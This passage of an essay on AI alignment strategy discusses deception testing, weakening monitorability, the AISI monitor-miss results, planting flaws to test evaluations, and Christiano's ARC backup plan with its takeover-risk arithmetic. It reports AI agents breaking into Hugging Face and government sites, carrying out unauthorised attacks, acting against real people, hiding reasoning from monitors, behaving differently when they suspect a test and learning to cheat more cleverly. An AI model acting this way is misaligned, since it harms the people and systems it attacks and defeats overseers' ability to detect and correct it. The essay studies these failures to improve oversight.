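The episode shows that tests can reveal deception and that a company may act on the result at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence about undetected failures, because a model that fails a test has not hidden its fault from that test. The next model's results will also be harder to interpret if OpenAI trains it to do well on the same tests. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's 2026 lectures, Christiano thinks that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly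 instead of stopping (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

Developers also rely on monitors, often AI models themselves, that read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. AISI had warned in May that this was likely and then measured it in new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties weakened faster than they had expected.

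A reassuring result can become outdated quickly under these conditions. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities of whether models can change their written reasoning on request. None of the 13 models tested succeeded more than about 15% of the time. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the later GPT-6 Astra could do so most of the time when the reasoning was of moderate length. The earlier study was correct about the models it tested, but its result did not hold for a newer model within the year.

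AISI's findings also have limits. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns 'mental arithmetic' and can evade monitoring?") notes that the models left things out of their reasoning under explicit instructions to do so. Even then, they had difficulty keeping this up over very long stretches, and AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

Weaker monitoring makes a drop in warnings harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many serious warnings of misalignment for GPT-6 Astra as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the number of warnings would also have halved if it had misbehaved as often as Sol and OpenAI had detected half as large a share of the misbehavior.

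GPT-6 Astra compared less favourably in an AISI test of simulated security work, where it carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks were substantially less frequent when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits. The tests measured different things, so both results can be right, but a developer who had seen only one would have had a misleading picture.

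Models also detect when they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) ("AI writes false justifications for its own answers") reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes analysed from real use.

A test can still be informative when a model recognises it most of the time. Suppose a misaligned model suspects a test in 83.7% of runs and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in half of the others. It would pass any single run about 92% of the time, but would pass 20 independent runs in a row only about 18% of the time. Figures based on what models write may understate how often they suspect a test, because a model can suspect one without writing that down.

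Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) ("OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety") mentions an OpenAI study in which models that thought more about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The difference between a test and real use is a reason to distrust the test's figures, but it doesn't show whether they make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it is in use.

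The year's accidents are relevant to Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that took sustained action against real people during one of AISI's evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its work by October.

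The iterative approach is supported by the fact that these failures eventually became visible, people survived them, and the organisations changed their practices. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control. Such warnings make the situation easier to manage than it would be if no one could recover from the first serious failure.

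But the accidents also suggest that experiments can be dangerous, whereas both sides tend to assume that the danger begins with release. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, and AISI's happened during a safety evaluation. A researcher planning an experiment on a very capable system therefore has to consider what harm the experiment could do if the objection is right.

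### Building in a flaw to test the tests

The calculation above needs an estimate of how often a flawed method or model would pass. Researchers can measure this by creating the flaw themselves:

1. They train some models to have a particular hidden fault, and train others in the same way without it.
2. They give both kinds to testers who do not know which is which.
3. They count how many of the flawed models pass and how many of the sound ones do.

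Suppose the testers pass 4 of 20 flawed models. That suggests a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing, but with so few models the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If sound models pass 95% of the time, a pass would lower a 50% chance that a model is flawed to between 6% and 32%. The experiment would still be useful, because if the testers had passed 18 of the 20 flawed models, the developers would have learned that the test was nearly worthless.

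A recent AISI study of a monitor shows that whether an experiment reveals a failure can depend greatly on how researchers prepare the flaw. The researchers instructed an agent, rather than training it, to carry out a harmful side task while avoiding detection. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests, and 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks more carefully.

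The miss rate affects how much a developer can rely on a monitor's silence. Suppose a developer thinks an agent is equally likely to have done something harmful or not, and the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose also that the monitor stays silent after 95% of harmless work. If it misses 0.5% of harmful actions, the chance of harm falls from 50% to about 0.5%. If it misses 23%, the chance falls only to about 19%.

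Yudkowsky accepts that people could learn something by producing failures early, but he names three conditions. They have to predict which failures will appear later, produce those failures in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones. He doubts that anyone will meet all three for every dangerous problem.

Training left unusually clear traces in some secret-keeping models, and it is difficult to confirm that a model is really lying. Both facts support his doubt about producing the right kind of failure. A flaw that people planted recently may be easier to find than one that developed gradually over a long training run.

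Yudkowsky's conditions are demanding because he wants to catch every lethal problem. To weigh a single objection, researchers need to produce only the failure it describes. For the human simulator, they could deliberately train a reporter to say what people would believe, mix it with reporters trained to be honest, and see whether their proposed test can pick it out. If it can't, good scores on that test don't answer the objection, and the researchers should improve the test before doing more work on the method.

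OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring in real use and AI agents that deliberately search for misbehaviour. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and what the agents find depends on how much access and computing power they have. Researchers could estimate how much each method contributes by planting flaws in models. One group could build the models and keep some kinds of flaw secret from the group designing the tests. This would roughly measure how well the tests find faults that their designers had not anticipated.

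## Deciding how much effort an objection should redirect

A good test of an objection can take months, and researchers, funders and laboratories often have to act before they have the result. They can stop the work, redesign the method, claim less for it, test the disputed assumption, or fund a second approach that would still work if the objection were right.

### Ways to respond

Stopping is reasonable if a theorem covers both the method and the goal, or if nobody is likely to reach the goal in time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is a founder of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks from their internal workings. According to Rob Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because the obstacles are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. Other experts can reasonably disagree with this judgement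 about pace. Christiano also considers a similar goal extremely hard, but is still pursuing it.

Redesigning the method is better if the objection identifies the step that fails. Debate researchers did this after the physics experiments of 2020, but the prover-estimator protocol did not appear until five years later.

Researchers can also continue the same experiments but claim less for the method. This takes almost no extra effort, and it warns people who might otherwise use the method for a task it can't do. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which warns that debate may fail when pieces of evidence share the same errors. But a company in a hurry may adopt the method and ignore the warning.

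When an objection shows only what could happen, testing the disputed assumption is a suitable response. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, proved a result about contrast-consistent search and then ran experiments to see which probes training actually finds.

Whether a test is worth running depends on how much work it could save. Suppose a laboratory is about to spend ten researcher-years on a method, and thinks there is an even chance that an objection makes the method worthless. A test takes one researcher-year, and the method would fail it 80% of the time if the objection is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. Running the test first avoids about four researcher-years of wasted work on average, with a 2.5% chance of abandoning a method that works. If the whole project needed only one researcher-year, the laboratory might as well build the method and see whether it works.

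Funding a second approach makes most sense when the existing methods could all fail for the same reason, which is Christiano's argument for ARC.

### Christiano's backup plan

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, after two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency.

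He divides most current research into three kinds, and thinks each has a weakness that more effort may not repair:

- **Shaping how models generalise from their training.** Very capable models might learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details.
- **Monitoring models and limiting what they can do.** This stops working once people cannot recognise a malicious act even when someone points it out.
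- **Detecting misalignment.** Developers may find a problem and have no remedy except more of the other two kinds of work, or a delay.

Christiano expects even a successful delay to be chaotic and to last months or years rather than decades, so he wants some people to develop an alternative now. He also doubts that researchers will learn much by waiting to see how current methods fail, because he sees nothing conceptually new between the Hugging Face break-in and an attempted takeover.

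ARC's plan to explain networks mechanistically depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he considers less likely than not. He thinks the plan could work even if training reliably produces models that game their training. That makes the plan a more useful backup than another attempt to shape generalisation with the same chance of success.

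He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Allowing for some smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years will remove a couple of percent of the risk of an AI takeover, for example reducing it from 20% to 19.6%. If fifty projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, together they would reduce it from 20% to about 7%.

If ARC fails, Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which reduces the expected time spent on the gamble. For example, a three-year project with a 10% chance of success would take an average of 1.9 years if 60% of failures became clear after one year.

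### How the estimate depends on its parts

Christiano does not show how he combined these figures, but the following assumptions reproduce his result:

1. There is a 25% chance that existing methods break down.
2. If they do, there is a 50% chance of a takeover.
3. If ARC succeeds, it removes 80% of that risk.
4. Working now raises ARC's chance of success from 6% to 10%.

Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.04 gives 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The 25% is the middle of Christiano's range and the 10% is his, but the other figures are only illustrative. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

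| Change | Fall in takeover risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Existing methods have a 20% chance of breaking down | 0.32 |
| They have a 30% chance | 0.48 |
| They are certain to break down | 1.60 |
| ARC's chance of success is 1%, and would be 0.6% without the work now | 0.04 |
| ARC's chance would be 9% without the work now | 0.10 |
| Success removes only 20% of the risk | 0.10 |

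Moving within the 20–30% range hardly changes the benefit, and even certainty that existing methods will fail only quadruples it. Disagreement about whether ARC can succeed matters much more. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, put the full plan's chance of success at about zero, which would remove nearly all the benefit. A funder would therefore learn more from ARC's progress on small trained networks than from another argument about how long current methods will last. Christiano told a commenter that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

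The benefit also has to be compared with what the same people could achieve elsewhere. In this example, existing methods break down and lead to a takeover 12.5% of the time. The other 7.5 percentage points of risk come from developers who could have made existing methods work but applied them badly. If 100 empirical teams together removed half of those 7.5 points, each would remove about 0.04 points on average. ARC would be ten times as valuable as an average team if it had a 10% chance of success, but only about as valuable as one if it had a 1% chance.

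This also explains how Christiano can recommend ARC while thinking that many people should do empirical work. A backup plan does not need 100 teams, and he expects applying existing methods well to matter in most cases. He says that technical people should, by default, work on reducing the chance that developers apply them badly. He thinks he focused too much on inventing new methods in 2016, and now believes the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for the most promising fundamentally new methods.

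### Whether existing methods work at all

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* could not see how existing methods might "break down" later when, by Christiano's own account, today's models are already misaligned. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant only that developers can no longer use a method to get competitive work from an AI system without the system taking over. He thinks that current systems will not take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

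The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning in situations vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that nothing in use has a real chance of scaling. The commenter added that the recent security incidents seemed to happen at similar rates in every company's models, even though some companies had invested far more in alignment than others. Supervision was also so poor that nobody noticed for weeks that agents were hacking outside companies. Christiano counts adjustments to reinforcement learning as an existing method and is more hopeful about them, but neither offered evidence that would settle the matter.

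The incidents show that companies supervise their agents badly, but they are weaker evidence about what careful supervision could achieve, since hardly anyone has tried it at that scale. If developers have neglected simple precautions, adding them may be the best use of the next researcher's time. Christiano himself calls the unused potential of existing methods one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

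### The November warning

Christiano's risk estimates rose between September and November. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) ("An OpenAI board member warned of a high risk") reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. At the Hinton Lectures in November, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He said the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he hoped for much better. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) recounts that later that month Christiano described the risk over the next year as nearer 10% than 1%, and gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

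These estimates are personal judgements, and Christiano said in the lectures that nobody has a quantitative model behind such numbers. A higher risk makes ARC's success more valuable, but a shorter deadline makes it less likely. If the chance of a takeover after existing methods break down rose from 50% to 75%, and the boost to ARC's chance of success fell by a third, the benefit would still be 0.4 points.

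The warning strengthens the case for slowing development, which would give every approach more time. In his final lecture he called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Christiano and Wiblin describe ARC's work as a backup in case today's methods completely fail, so his return to ARC is not a reason to neglect those methods.

### Who should work on the hard problems

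Wentworth would redirect far more effort. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that selection affects companies as well as individual researchers. In his story, the head of an AI laboratory consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is incompatible with racing to build general AI, and the other holds a view that can be loosely read as permitting it. The company adopts an even more convenient version of the second view. If Wentworth is right, a laboratory should not be the only judge of an objection that would slow it down, and an outside reviewer could decide in advance which test results would justify stopping.

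Wentworth also wants the field to recruit people with the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and to let them form a community mostly separate from current alignment research. An organiser of training programmes disagreed, based on experience recruiting mathematics olympiad medallists and students from a leading French university. The people who later did well were mostly those who already cared about the problem, reasoned well about evidence and shared their work. This is one person's experience, mainly with students rather than postdocs, but it suggests that technical skill is not enough. A reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensible attention to problems people can solve.

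Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whose work MIRI once supported, shares Wentworth's wish for a separate community but wants it to combine mathematical theory with experiments that test theorists' hypotheses and produce the data they most need. This would help keep the community's theory connected to real networks. It would also put experiments such as the comparison of stable and unstable arguments in debate ahead of measurements of average accuracy.

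In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for moving effort in the opposite direction. He estimated that perhaps 300 researchers worked on the safety of advanced AI, compared with 100,000 or more in machine learning, and thought too many of the 300 were doing theory disconnected from real models. He wanted researchers to use theory to choose methods that might scale, then test them on current models. One of his examples was a new unsupervised method for detecting whether a model is honest, evidently contrast-consistent search. That method failed the same year, which weakens his example but partly supports his approach, since proof and experiment together exposed the flaw quickly.

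A few people also think that someone should try to prove alignment impossible, because if everyone assumes that a solution exists, nobody will look for the proof that would save them the effort. One commenter compared the field to the mathematicians who hoped to show that mathematics was both complete and consistent, until Gödel proved that they could not.

In the commenter's example from computing, a network fault cuts off some of the computers that share a database. The database then cannot guarantee both that it answers every request and that every answer is up to date. Engineers still build such databases, but they decide in advance which guarantee to give up. A theorem about alignment would be similarly useful if it showed developers what they had to give up. Another proof that no perfect safety checker exists would not justify much funding, because Rice's theorem already established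 that.

### When proofs become cheap

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that the advances AI brought to mathematics that month surpassed those of the previous decade. Kearns and Roth had already reported in May, in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026), that AI tools could turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof.

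When proofs take less work, researchers can settle some objections faster. A theorist who suspects that a debate protocol is unsound could ask an AI system for a counterexample, and a proof checker could catch errors like the one in the first prover-estimator theorem. Definitions also become easier to test, because a bad one often has absurd consequences that someone must derive before the problem is visible.

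Someone still has to state the problem precisely. Nobody can yet ask for a proof of ARC's main conjecture, because ARC has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimator. If a theorist spends half their time finding proofs and half deciding what to prove, getting proofs instantly can at most double their pace.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates research that people can check by experiment or proof from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking about it. He is more optimistic about automating the first kind, because people have a better record of judging science and mathematics than philosophy or predictions about the future. An objection to an alignment method usually involves both kinds. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about debate, and experiments can show whether human judges meet its conditions. But whether the experimental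 results apply to much more capable AI systems is largely a matter of argument.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is less optimistic about experiments for this reason. Writing code and proving theorems have clear standards of success, but people lack clear standards for judging what an experiment implies about a dangerous system, or for dividing resources between lines of research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

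AI is reducing the effort that experiments take too, so theory does not automatically become the better use of researchers' time. Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures, such as deception. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. It also did well in a separate audit of the model's behaviour in multi-turn conversations. However, the agents had benchmarks to improve, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that no benchmark measures.

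Wentworth's argument about selection may soon apply to theorists too. If an AI system can produce a correct theorem in an afternoon, a theorist can build up a long list of results without getting closer to a safe system, much as Bob did with his experiments on debate. Before paying for a theorem, funders could ask which experiment or decision it would change.

Progress in AI makes proofs easier to produce, but it also leaves less time to use them. Christiano called the surge in mathematics a warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning research surged too. He expects that AI systems may keep producing superficially impressive but poor conceptual work even after they become good at technical tasks. ARC is therefore hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible, while its researchers try to work out the ideas themselves.
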